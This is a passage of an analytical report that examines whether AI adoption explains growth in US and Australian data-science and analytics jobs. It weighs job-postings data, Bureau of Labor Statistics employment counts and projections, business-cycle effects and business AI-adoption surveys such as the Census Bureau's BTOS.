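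Even postings for machine learning engineers followed this pattern. In early 2025 they were 59 per cent above their early-2020 level but 47 per cent below their peak. They must therefore have tripled in about two years (1.59/0.53 = 3) and then fallen by nearly half while interest in AI was growing quickly. Over the five years they did far better than postings for most technology jobs, since only 28 of the 149 common job titles were above their early-2020 level.

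Interview Query's *Indeed Data Shows Most Tech Hiring Collapsed* presents data scientists as an exception to the collapse. It reports that postings for them rose 15 per cent over three years and account for 958 of every million postings. These figures and those showing a decline in the broader category both come from Indeed, and they can both be right, because a three-year comparison leaves out some of the boom and bust, and "data scientist" is a single job title in a category that also covers analysts. If data scientist postings did grow while the category shrank, postings for analysts and other titles must have fallen further than the category.

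Human Resources Director's *AI hiring surge forces employers to rethink workforce plans* (August 2026) reported that AI and data postings had risen by 80 per cent in a year. The figure comes from *AI Drives Surge in Technical Hiring, But Early Career Hiring Hit Hard*, a press release from DataCamp, which sells courses in AI and data skills. DataCamp used Lightcast data on two million postings in 85 regions worldwide from January 2024 to April 2026. Postings for AI engineers rose by 255 per cent and those for generative AI engineers by 197 per cent, but postings for data scientists, data analysts and business intelligence staff each rose by less than 50 per cent.

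"Less than 50 per cent" could mean 45 or 5, and the release gives no growth rate for all postings, so it is unclear how data jobs grew relative to postings overall. The figures are also worldwide, which may explain part of the contrast with the American decline. They do show that advertised demand grew fastest for engineers who build AI, who fall outside the data occupations. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) likewise found that postings for "AI specialist" jobs rose by 68.9 per cent from 2024 to 2025, compared with 8.6 per cent for all jobs. But PwC includes any job that requires advanced AI skills such as machine learning in this category, which would cover many data scientists.

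Experience requirements have changed direction since the Australian study. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025) compared senior and standard versions of the same American technology jobs. In over three-quarters of the pairs, postings for the senior version had fallen less or grown more since early 2020. A large supply of applicants could explain this, but so could AI that does junior work.

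In Australia, ANZ's *Job Ads see another rise* (2026) reported that job ads had trended upwards in every state during the year to August, while demand in data and analytics had fallen modestly in recent months. Dawson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with data jobs continuing to grow as the rest of the market slowed.

### How many data postings mention AI

In December 2025, 45 per cent of American data and analytics postings on Indeed mentioned AI, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. This was the highest share of any field, compared with 15 per cent in marketing and 4.2 per cent across all postings. But Indeed counts the keyword "data science" as a mention of AI, so a posting for a data scientist can count as an AI posting because of the job title, even if the work involves only making charts and calculating averages.

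The share of postings that mention AI can rise even if the number of AI jobs doesn't. For every 100 data and analytics postings in February 2020, there were about 60 in January 2026. If 45 per cent of those 60 mentioned AI, 27 did and 33 did not. Suppose that 25 of the original 100 mentioned AI (an invented figure). Postings that mention AI would have increased only from 25 to 27, while the others fell from 75 to 33. The share would have risen from 25 to 45 per cent almost entirely because there were fewer other postings. Across technology jobs as a whole, however, Indeed Hiring Lab found that the number of AI postings did grow, by about 45 per cent between February 2020 and the end of 2025, while total technology postings fell by 34 per cent.

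The meaning of "AI" in these ads has also changed. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta tracked AI skills in more than 400 million American job postings from Lightcast, covering 2010 to August 2024. Until 2017, employers sought these skills mainly in a handful of occupations, notably computer scientists, data scientists and statisticians. By 2024, AI skills appeared in at least 1 per cent of postings in nearly a quarter of all occupations. Machine learning terms made up 40 to 50 per cent of the AI skills listed between 2010 and 2016 but 30 per cent in 2024, as employers turned to broader terms containing "AI".

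Indeed's figures show two waves of growth in the share of job postings that mention AI. Machine learning and modelling jobs drove the first, from mid-2020 to early 2022, and the share then fell as hiring for those jobs declined. Generative AI drove the second, which began in mid-2023. During the first wave, AI mentions and technology postings rose together, as they would if predictive machine learning complemented data work, though this would also happen if a boom lifted both. During the second, AI mentions have reached record levels while data postings have stayed far below their old level. This is hard to reconcile with generative AI causing a large rise in demand for data staff, though postings might have fallen further without it.

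### What advertisements miss

Many jobs never appear in online ads. Dawson and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of Australian job ads were online, and the Atlanta Fed puts the share of US vacancies advertised online at 60 to 70 per cent. Online ads overrepresent managers and professionals, who accounted for 52.8 per cent of the Australian ads in 2018 but only 36.2 per cent of employment. Data jobs are professional jobs, so online ads cover them relatively well, but measuring their growth relative to all ads is a poor substitute for measuring it relative to all jobs. Magrini (2025), writing for Lightcast, which sells job-ad data, points out in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* that ads also miss firms that train their own staff in AI.

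Coverage also changes over time. If the online share of vacancies rises from 40 to 60 per cent, online ads increase by half even if the total number of vacancies stays the same. Changes at one website can have the same effect. The Australian job site SEEK changed the make-up of its data, partly by adding company listings, and told readers not to compare the new figures with earlier reports. Websites also change their methods. According to FRED's *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), Indeed adopted a new seasonal adjustment in January 2021 and recalculated its earlier figures, which may now differ significantly from those first published.

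Even within one country, two series of job ads can move in opposite directions. ANZ saw Australian ads trending upwards in 2026, but SEEK's were 6.4 per cent lower in October than a year before, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. Over the same year, SEEK's ads that mention AI skills rose by 72.6 per cent. The ANZ and SEEK series cover slightly different months, but an analyst who compared the growth of data ads with that of all ads would get a different result from each.

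Duplicates are a particular problem for Lightcast, which gathers ads from thousands of websites. An employer may advertise one vacancy on three of them, and a recruitment agency may add a fourth ad with different wording. If employers start to use more websites and Lightcast fails to match all the copies, the count rises. One ad can also fall under several job titles. *Prompt Engineer* (2025) collected 20,662 ads for five kinds of AI and data job after removing duplicates, but its totals for the five jobs sum to 22,608, presumably because some ads were counted under more than one job.

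A well-known job title can have few openings. In April 2025, the same collection contained only 72 ads for prompt engineers, who write instructions for generative AI, compared with 6,782 for data analysts and 5,524 for data scientists. Changes in job titles can also make demand look lower than it is. Interview Query suggests that employers may be shifting from "data scientist" to titles such as "applied scientist" and "analytics engineer". If so, some of the apparent fall in data postings is relabelling, and some of the earlier rise may have been too.

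An ad that mentions AI is also not always for a job that involves it. Indeed Hiring Lab analysed the text around AI terms in several hundred thousand American postings from July 2024 to June 2025. About 52 per cent of the postings concerned building AI or using it directly. Roughly a quarter gave no clear context, as when an employer called itself "an AI-first company", and almost 14 per cent referred to AI that the employer used for recruitment. In food preparation, recruitment accounted for 95 per cent of the mentions. Data and analytics was among the fields where mentions most often concerned building or using AI, so vague wording matters less there than in most jobs. Ads may also be leaving out AI skills more often, because, as Magrini notes, some employers now think them too ordinary to list.

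Researchers must also choose which words count as AI, and their choices give different totals. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that 2.5 per cent of American postings mention AI skills, well below Indeed's 4.2 per cent for December 2025. Lightcast revises its list of AI skills every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, so part of any increase could come from a longer list. The Atlanta Fed's version had 173 skills, and Magrini's has more than 350. The longer list may have only a small effect, because Lightcast's reported growth of 55 per cent in a year implies a share of about 1.6 per cent for 2024, almost exactly what the Atlanta Fed found with the shorter list.

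Finally, Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that 95 per cent of employers have no AI postings and that 1 per cent of companies account for 90 per cent of all AI postings. This makes AI postings a doubtful measure of how many firms have adopted AI. It also means that if a few very large employers add a sentence about AI to their standard job description, the national share of postings that mention AI can rise noticeably without any change in whom they want to hire.

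## Evidence from employment statistics and the business cycle

The official count of American data scientists has more than doubled since 2021, while Indeed job postings for data work rose sharply and then fell well below their pre-pandemic level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its count on a survey of employers, which covers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. The count includes people who never answered an advertisement but excludes the self-employed.

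The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first separate estimate for data scientists covers May 2021. The 2024 figures below come from *Data Scientists salary*, a web page that reproduces the Bureau's numbers.

| May | Data scientists | Change on previous year | Mean annual wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 105,980 | – | $108,660 |
| 2022 | 159,630 | +51% | $115,240 |
| 2023 | 192,710 | +21% | $119,040 |
| 2024 | 233,440 | +21% | $124,590 |
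| 2025 | 262,440 | +12% | $126,800 |

Employment of data scientists rose 148 per cent in four years, or about 25 per cent a year. Total wage and salary employment grew by only about 10 per cent over those years, from roughly 141 million jobs to 155 million, so data scientists went from 0.75 to 1.69 in every thousand jobs. Sampling error is far too small to matter, since the standard error was 2.4 per cent even in 2021, when the estimate was least precise.

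Pay might show whether the growth came from demand or from a larger supply of graduates, but the latest figures are ambiguous. Data scientists' median hourly pay rose by 6.8 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, from $54.13 to $57.80, compared with about 3 per cent for the median American worker. This suggests stronger demand, but data scientists' mean wage rose by only 1.8 per cent.

### A new code and a three-year average

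Data scientists got their own code only in the 2018 revision of the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's list of occupations, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics took several years to switch its survey to the new codes. According to the Bureau's *The May 2021 estimates*, that year's figures were the first based entirely on surveys that used the 2018 codes. For May 2020, the Bureau had published a combined figure of 59,680 for data scientists and miscellaneous mathematical occupations.

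A year later, data scientists alone numbered 105,980. One part of the group is very unlikely to have grown to 1.8 times the size of the whole group in a single year, especially during a pandemic. Most of the jump must come from changes in how workers were counted, so the two years can't be compared. The 2020 figure was still based partly on surveys that used the old codes, and data scientists whose employers had listed them under statistics or software would not have appeared in the combined group.

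The new code may have continued to affect the estimates after 2021, because employers need time to get used to a new category. In Texas, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate rose from 5,850 in 2021 to 13,780 in 2022 and 20,560 in 2023. Hiring alone seems unlikely to explain that much growth in two years.

Recoding could also have produced much of the increase in data scientists. In May 2025 the US had 898,280 management analysts and 899,580 market research analysts and marketing specialists. If employers had moved a number of workers equal to 5 per cent of those two groups into the new category, they would have added about 90,000 data scientists, more than half of the rise since 2021, and the change would have been hard to see in the figures for the older occupations.

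The other reason for caution is that the Bureau pools six half-yearly panels of employers, collected over three years. This gives it enough responses to estimate small occupations, but it blurs the timing. Let x be the average number of data scientists that one year's two panels would give by themselves. If all six panels count equally, then

published estimate for year t = (x_t + x_{t−1} + x_{t−2}) / 3

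Two successive estimates have four panels in common, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

published change = (x_t − x_{t−3}) / 3

The published change for one year is therefore the average yearly change over three years. Suppose an occupation grows by 30,000 a year and then stops growing. The published figures will still rise by 20,000 in the first year after the stop and by 10,000 in the second, and will stop rising only in the third.

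By the same arithmetic, the rise of 29,000 between the 2024 and 2025 estimates means that the latest panels had about 87,000 more data scientists than those of three years before. It doesn't show when in the three years they arrived. The average panel behind the May 2025 figure was also 15 months old. (All of this is approximate. The Bureau brings each workplace's total employment up to date, and it fills in the staffing of workplaces that it didn't survey from similar ones that it did, so the panels don't count exactly equally.)

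Australia has changed its occupational classification since Dawson and colleagues had to look for data scientists among the "ICT Business Analysts". The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) first added data analysts and data scientists in an update of the old classification, according to *Analytics professionals celebrate ABS recognition*, an announcement by IAPA, the analysts' professional institute. In December 2024 the ABS replaced that classification with *OSCA* (2024), which the Australian Treasury (2024) described as the first major update since 2006.

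Data analysts have the code 223231 and data scientists 223234 in the visa consultancy Y-Axis's copy of the new list. Australia can therefore count the two separately, which isn't possible with the American statistics, but it has little historical data so far. The Australian Bureau of Statistics planned to release recoded figures from the 2021 census in September 2026 and occupation figures from the 2026 census in October 2027, so two censuses can't be compared until the second release. The codes may also change again, since a public consultation on a draft update closed in September 2026.

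### The official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, shows the number of data scientists growing by 34.6 per cent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3.5 per cent for all jobs. FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* puts the increase at 95,400 jobs and ranks data scientists as the third-fastest-growing occupation. The projected growth is only about 3 per cent a year. The occupation grew by 12 per cent in the latest survey year, and at that rate it would reach the projected ten-year increase in about two and a half years.

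The Bureau's stated reason is that digital tools and AI will continue to spread through the economy, and that firms will want data scientists to develop, improve and use them. A year earlier its reasons were less settled. It projected growth of 33.5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, and then explained that one number in several ways:

- In its table of the factors behind each projection, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the growth down to the larger amounts of digital data that businesses would collect. It gave the same reason, in almost the same words, for statisticians and operations research analysts. The table does mention AI as a source of demand for other occupations, such as computer network architects.
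- In its August 2025 news release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) cited both the building of AI models and the growing amount of data.
- In July 2026, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), the same 33.5 per cent appears as an example of job growth that AI adoption is expected to fuel.

A count of about 371,000 data scientists in 2035 would be consistent with either widespread AI adoption or simply a lot more data. The projection is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other, even if it proves correct.

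The method also assumes part of the answer. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, its economists extend historical trends, then adjust them for developments such as AI where they find convincing evidence of a change. Past growth in data jobs therefore carries into the projection whatever its cause, including recoding. Where the economists adjust for AI, they build its effect on jobs into the projection, so the result cannot be used to test whether AI has an effect.

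The Bureau also assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. If faster progress raised productivity equally in every industry, its employment figures would not change, and the same number of workers would produce more. If progress were faster in some industries than in others, the figures would change, but the Bureau has no data for estimating such differences and chose not to guess. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

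The Bureau also does not try to predict booms and recessions in its projection, and it assumes full employment in the final year. A recession in 2034 could make the projection badly wrong even if AI's effect on data work did not change.

### Growing industries or more data staff in each

An occupation can grow because the industries that employ it grow, or because each industry employs more of it per worker. A *shift-share decomposition* separates the two. Let Eᵢ be total employment in industry i and sᵢ the share of its workers who are data scientists. The number of data scientists is then the sum of sᵢ × Eᵢ over all industries, and its change between two years is

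change = Σ (average sᵢ × change in Eᵢ) + Σ (average Eᵢ × change in sᵢ)

where each average is the mean of the first and last year. The first sum is the effect of industry growth and the second is the effect of staffing. Using averages, instead of the first year's values, makes the two add up exactly to the total change.

The Bureau's pages on data scientists for 2021 and 2023 give their number in selected industries and their percentage of each industry's workforce, which together imply the industry's total employment. Computer systems design had 16,620 data scientists in 2021, or 0.73 per cent of about 2.28 million workers, and 23,150 in 2023, or 0.91 per cent of about 2.54 million. Industry growth accounts for about 2,190 of the 6,530 added data scientists (the average share of 0.82 per cent times the extra 267,000 workers). The rise in their share of the workforce accounts for about 4,340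 (0.18 percentage points times the average workforce of 2.41 million).

The table gives the same calculation for the five largest employers of data scientists that the Bureau lists in both years.

| Industry | Data scientists, 2021 | Data scientists, 2023 | Rise due to industry growth | Rise due to staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | 16,620 | 23,150 | 2,190 | 4,340 |
| Management of companies (head offices) | 12,570 | 19,060 | 1,480 | 5,010 |
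| Management and technical consulting | 7,270 | 12,720 | 1,720 | 3,730 |
| Scientific research and development | 5,840 | 10,130 | 1,110 | 3,180 |
| Software publishers | 3,710 | 8,080 | 1,180 | 3,190 |
| Total | 46,010 | 73,140 | 7,680 | 19,450 |

Staffing accounts for 72 per cent of the rise in these five industries. These industries were expanding quickly, though, and account for less than a third of the national increase. Treating all other industries as one puts staffing's share of the national rise of 86,730 at about 84 per cent. That figure ignores shifts among the other industries, such as jobs moving from shops to banks, so the true share could be somewhat different.

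Between the 2022 and 2023 estimates, the number of data scientists at insurance carriers rose 39 per cent, from 8,320 to 11,590, while the industry's total employment hardly changed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, insurers and related firms employed 10 per cent of all data scientists by 2024, almost as many as the computer systems design industry.

This is good evidence against the idea that data jobs grew mainly because technology firms or the economy as a whole got bigger. It doesn't show whether the cause was AI or wider use of data, because an insurer that builds a fraud model and one that starts to analyse ten years of claims both employ more data scientists per worker. Relabelling existing jobs also raises the share of data scientists without any hiring. Outsourcing can mislead too, because if a retailer closes its analytics team and buys the same work from a consultancy,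 the share falls in retail and rises in consulting.

### Boom, cooling and the size of the cycle

The employment data can't show how data hiring responded to the 2020 slump, which ought to be the best test of whether it follows the business cycle. The first separate count of data scientists, for May 2021, pools survey panels going back to November 2018, so it mixes data from before and during the slump. The best payroll evidence, from ADP Research, starts in January 2021. The remaining evidence for 2020 is mainly job postings, and Indeed's published account of the period doesn't break them down finely enough to isolate data scientists.

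The later years are better covered. ADP Research used payroll records for more than 10,000 data scientists, whom it identified by job title, so the official codes don't affect its results. Their pay growth slowed after the boom of 2022 and 2023. The official count followed a similar pattern, rising most in the first year and least in the last. Both slowdowns would be expected if the business cycle affects data hiring, but employers still learning to use the new code could also explain the large first rise in the official count.

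The payroll figures up to March 2026 depart from this pattern. Pay growth for data scientists accelerated again in 2026, which ADP Research interprets as a possible new wave of demand. But Indeed postings for data jobs were still depressed in January. Employers may be competing for experienced data scientists while advertising few junior jobs. Having fewer low-paid beginners would also raise typical pay in the occupation even if nobody got a larger rise, so the acceleration is weaker evidence of demand than it looks.

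The cycle seems to have affected the timing of growth, but could it account for the amount? A simple model helps:

growth in data jobs = trend + β × growth in all jobs

Here β is the percentage rise in data jobs that a 1 per cent rise in total employment brings. If the business cycle explained all the growth in data jobs, the trend would be zero. β would then have to be about 14, because total employment grew by about 10 per cent from 2021 to 2025 while the number of data scientists grew by 148 per cent. With a β that high, a recession that cut total employment by 5 per cent would eliminate about 70 per cent of data scientists' jobs, which is implausible. Even if half of the measured growth came from recoding, β would still have to be about 7.

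With a more believable β of 3, the cycle would explain growth of about 31 per cent, or a fifth of the total. The remainder would still include recoding as well as AI and data. (The choice of 3 is only for illustration. Five estimates from overlapping panels, all from a period in which total employment rose, are far too few to measure β.)

### Interest rates and technology firms

Total employment is a crude measure of the business cycle, because low interest rates may matter more to technology firms than to most employers. Many young technology firms depend on investors' money, and they hire far more data scientists for their size than a typical firm does. Frank and colleagues studied interest rates and unemployment, but their occupational groups were too broad to show the effect on data scientists separately.

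The official tables allow a rough check. If easy finance for technology firms had driven the growth in data jobs, those jobs should have grown fastest in technology firms and in the places where they cluster. They did not:

| | 2021 | 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design and software publishers | 20,330 | 31,230 | 54% |
| All other industries | 85,650 | 161,480 | 89% |
| San Francisco and San Jose areas | 8,820 | 13,910 | 58% |
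| Rest of the US | 97,160 | 178,800 | 84% |

The number of data scientists in the San Francisco and San Jose areas was almost the same in 2023 as in 2022 (13,830), while the national figure rose by a fifth. Interest rates, and the layoffs and falling share prices that accompanied them, may well have contributed to the lack of growth in these areas, but most American data scientists work elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because technology firms probably recognised the job title early, so recoding after 2021 may have added more data scientists in other industries than in technology.

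Low interest rates also made it cheaper for banks, insurers and manufacturers to invest in computer systems, including AI. The table can't rule out this effect. If it was important, low rates would have increased demand for data scientists and analysts partly by encouraging AI adoption, so interest rates and AI adoption are not really rival explanations.

### How a slump can raise demand for technical staff

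The cyclical explanation, as described so far, is that data hiring rises in booms and falls in slumps. If so, Dawson and colleagues' finding that data hiring outpaced a weak market in Australia counts against a cyclical cause. Hershbein and Kahn's 2018 study of the Great Recession gives a reason to doubt this inference.

Their comparison of metropolitan areas used nearly 100 million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, collected by the same company that later supplied the Australian data. In hard-hit areas, the share of advertisements with an education requirement rose by about 5 percentage points, or 16 per cent, as did the share with an experience requirement. Requirements for computer skills and for cognitive skills such as problem-solving rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, or 8 to 12 per cent.

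Most of the increase in requirements outlasted the recovery. This counts against the simplest explanation, opportunism, in which employers ask for a degree because so many people are looking for work that they can still fill the job. Such employers should drop the requirement once applicants become scarce again. Hershbein and Kahn found that the firms that had raised their requirements early in the recovery were the ones that kept them high.

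Those firms were also more likely to have invested in personal computers and other equipment. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, a summary of an earlier draft, likewise reports that opportunistic hiring is unlikely to explain the result.

Hershbein and Kahn argue that firms were reorganising. Reorganising costs less in a slump, because a firm that stops to install a new system and retrain its staff loses fewer sales than it would in a boom. The pattern across occupations supports this. Requirements rose most in clerical, administrative and sales jobs, where pay also grew relative to other jobs, as it might if the remaining work had become more skilled. In routine factory jobs, employers in hard-hit areas laid off workers without raising requirements for new hires.

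They did not study data scientists, but the argument easily extends to them. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 staff, of whom 10 are data scientists. In a slump it cuts its workforce to 900, replaces its old claims system and raises its data team to 13. Data jobs have grown by 30 per cent while total employment has fallen by 10 per cent. The slump caused the growth, because without it the insurer would have kept the old system for several more years. If the data team stays at 13 after the recovery, an analyst will see in the national figures a steady rise through both the slump and the recovery, and may conclude that the business cycle played no part in it.

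Data hiring that outpaces the market in a slump therefore rules out only the simple version of the cyclical explanation. Testing the other version would require comparing data hiring in areas that a slump hit hard with areas that it spared, as Hershbein and Kahn did for skills. Faster growth in the hard-hit areas would show that the slump contributed, but not what the firms had bought. If the insurer's new claims system uses machine learning, the insurer needed data scientists because of AI and hired them that year because of the slump, so both caused the three new jobs.

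## Evidence from surveys of AI adoption

Job advertisements and official employment counts do not record whether an employer uses AI. Adoption surveys collect this information from firms across whole economies, with widely different results. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives one estimate that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in late 2025 and another that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that did.

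### How an adoption survey works

The Census Bureau has asked American firms about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The survey samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees and divides them into six panels (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*). The Bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so it surveys each business every 12 weeks.

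The Census Bureau then weights the answers to match the country's mix of states, industries and firm sizes. For example, if 20 per cent of large firms and 10 per cent of small ones answered, each large respondent would represent five firms and each small one ten. Weighting can't correct the bias that arises if firms that use AI are more likely to answer than similar firms that don't. The risk of this bias grows as fewer firms respond. The response rate fell from about 16 per cent in the first months to around 10 per cent in the winter of 2025–26, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

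The Census Bureau emails the questionnaire to the company, and the person who opens it may work in accounts and know little about the firm's technology. In late 2025, about one respondent in ten chose "do not know". These firms tend to be larger, and in the first months they had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for AI users and 19 for non-users. The Census Bureau includes them in the total, which lowers the adoption rate. Without them, the rate for February 2024 would have been 6.0 per cent instead of 5.4.

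The definition of AI is a particular problem for a study of data jobs. The original question gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, and linked to a longer definition that also lists "data analytics" and "predictive analytics". A firm whose analysts make monthly sales charts could reasonably answer yes. Firms that used AI for data analytics employed 33 per cent of the workers at AI-using firms in the winter of 2023–24, a larger share than for any other application. Some of the correlation between AI use and data staff may therefore arise because respondents count data work as AI, much as Indeed counts "data science" as an AI keyword. Other firms answer no because they don't realise that their software contains AI.

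A yes answer also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI, though some surveys measure this. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, also covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the firm spends on it.

### Why consultancies report higher rates

In April 2023 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed about 1,700 people worldwide, and 55 per cent said that their organisation used AI in at least one function. Five months later the first BTOS reading was 3.7 per cent. Bonney and colleagues attribute much of the difference to who answered. About 15 per cent of McKinsey's respondents worked in technology, media and telecoms, but the American information sector, which covers those industries, accounts for only about 2.6 per cent of American employment. Construction firms, which rarely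 use AI, seem to be missing from McKinsey's sample. McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world output, which doesn't correct for industry or firm size.

The gap between McKinsey's survey and the BTOS remains wide. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey reported regular AI use in at least one function, and that 36 per cent of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The BTOS rate at the time was 20.6 per cent. McKinsey's figure may be about right for large companies, which presumably employ a large share of data scientists, but it is far too high for firms in general.

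Dawson and colleagues, who suggested that AI adoption had contributed to Australian demand for data staff, also relied on a McKinsey report for evidence of adoption, and the same caution applies. Official American figures from about the same time were low. In the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, 3.2 per cent of firms, employing 12.6 per cent of workers, used AI between 2016 and 2018. An earlier edition did not mention AI but asked about five technologies, including machine learning and automated guided vehicles. Just under 6 per cent of firms used at least one of them in about 2017. Goldschlag reports in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the rate was still about 6 per cent in the 2023 edition, which covered 2020 to 2022. Australia may have been ahead of or behind the US, but a high rate among ordinary Australian firms before 2019 would be surprising.

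Executives reported much higher AI adoption by early 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The survey is too recent to measure adoption in the years that Dawson and colleagues studied, and the 69 per cent figure combines all four countries, so it doesn't show Australia's rate.

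### Three versions of one question

The Census Bureau has changed its AI question twice, so the BTOS readings form three separate series. The readings since November 2025 come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the official results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| What the question covers | First reading | Last or latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI use "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (September 2025) |
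| AI use "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence or SI" | 24.2% (mid-October 2026) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |

The Census Bureau dropped the phrase "producing goods or services" from its survey question about AI use because firms misunderstood it. In test interviews, some respondents didn't think their business produced either. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting, according to Census Bureau notes quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

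AI use grew about 2.6-fold under the survey question's first wording and 1.4-fold under the second, or 3.7-fold combined. The latest reading is nearly seven times the first, taken three years earlier, but almost all of the remaining increase comes from the change in wording.

Researchers can't correct for the break by multiplying the old figures by a constant, because the jump differed by industry. According to Allen's figures, the rate rose from about 23 to 33 per cent in professional services (which include law, consulting and computer services) and from about 5 to 12 per cent in manufacturing. The rate in professional services was nearly five times manufacturing's under the old wording and less than three times under the new one.

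The second change followed an executive order on "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The question still mentions that the technology was formerly called AI, but its new examples include data analysis and forecasting, which might prompt more firms with data staff to answer yes. The overall rate has barely changed so far. The share of firms that don't know whether they use the technology has risen to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name is the reason.

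### How 18 per cent becomes 32 per cent

All the BTOS rates so far are *firm-weighted*: a hairdresser with two employees counts as much as a bank with 200,000. An *employment-weighted* rate is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The two are connected by a simple identity:

employment-weighted rate = firm-weighted rate × (average size of AI-using firms ÷ average size of all firms)

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. AI-using firms therefore had, on average, about 1.8 times as many employees as firms overall.

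The next table shows where the difference comes from. The shares of firms and workers are from Allen, and the rates of AI use are from Willison, averaged over six surveys to early October 2026. The rate for the smallest group is approximate because that group combines four narrower ones.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
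| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The average of these rates is about 23 per cent when weighted by the share of firms, almost exactly the rate for small firms, and about 34 per cent when weighted by the share of workers. The second figure is probably still too low, because the largest firms use AI more than others in the top group.

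The employment-weighted rate is the better one to compare with data hiring, because a firm with 10,000 employees can hire far more data scientists than a small firm can. But it doesn't measure how many people use AI, because it counts all 10,000 employees even if only the marketing department uses a chatbot. In a separate survey of individuals in November 2025, 41 per cent of American workers said they used generative AI at work.

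Weighting explains only part of the gap between the Census Bureau's AI adoption rate of 18 per cent and the employment-weighted rate of 78 per cent from the Atlanta Fed's survey of business executives. Allen considers sampling and weighting the most important reason for the difference, but weighting the Census Bureau's rate by employment raises it to 32 per cent, which accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points. Senior executives may know more about their firm's AI than whoever answers the Census Bureau's email, or they may feel pressure to report using it. Large firms that answered "do not know" also keep the Census Bureau's figure down.

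Ramp, which supplies company payment cards, measures AI adoption from payment records instead of survey answers. It counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. By this measure, 46.6 per cent of businesses used AI in December 2025 and 55.9 per cent in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), apparently using Ramp's data, describes the September figure as more than half of "all businesses". The BTOS rate in September was 23.8 per cent.

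Ramp's figure covers only its own customers, who may not be representative of American firms. It misses firms that use free tools or get AI as part of other software, and it counts a firm with a single subscription as an adopter.

### Had enough firms adopted AI when data hiring took off?

Advertisements for AI specialists grew quickly in the US from 2010, and Australian ads for data scientists and similar jobs were outpacing the market by 2014. An American adoption rate of 3.2 per cent several years later could still explain much hiring, because data scientists are a small occupation. The US has more than 6 million firms with employees, so 3.2 per cent is about 190,000 firms. In May 2021 the country had 105,980 data scientists, roughly one for every two of those 190,000.

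Employment-weighted rates allow a stricter test. AI-using firms had 12.6 per cent of American workers in 2016–18. To employ half of all data scientists, they would have needed about seven times as many per worker as other firms:

(0.5 ÷ 0.126) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.874) ≈ 7

That is believable, because computer systems design companies had 7.3 data scientists per thousand workers in 2021, nearly ten times the national average. Low adoption during the period of predictive machine learning therefore doesn't rule out even the strong form of the AI explanation, but it doesn't support it either, because no official survey recorded which firms employed the data scientists.

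McKinsey's surveys give slightly less support to AI adoption as the explanation. The share of respondents whose organisation used AI was about the same in 2021, 2022 and 2023, while the official number of American data scientists rose by 82 per cent. But part of that rise came from changes in how jobs were coded, and companies that already used AI may have been using much more of it, which a yes-or-no question wouldn't capture.

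AI adoption explains the growth in data scientists less easily in the generative AI period. Between September 2023 and September 2025, the BTOS rate rose by about 6 percentage points, or about 350,000 additional firms. The official count of data scientists rose by 69,730 between May 2023 and May 2025. Even if AI adopters had hired all of these additional data scientists, there would be only about one for every five new adopters, so most new adopters apparently began using AI without adding a data scientist.

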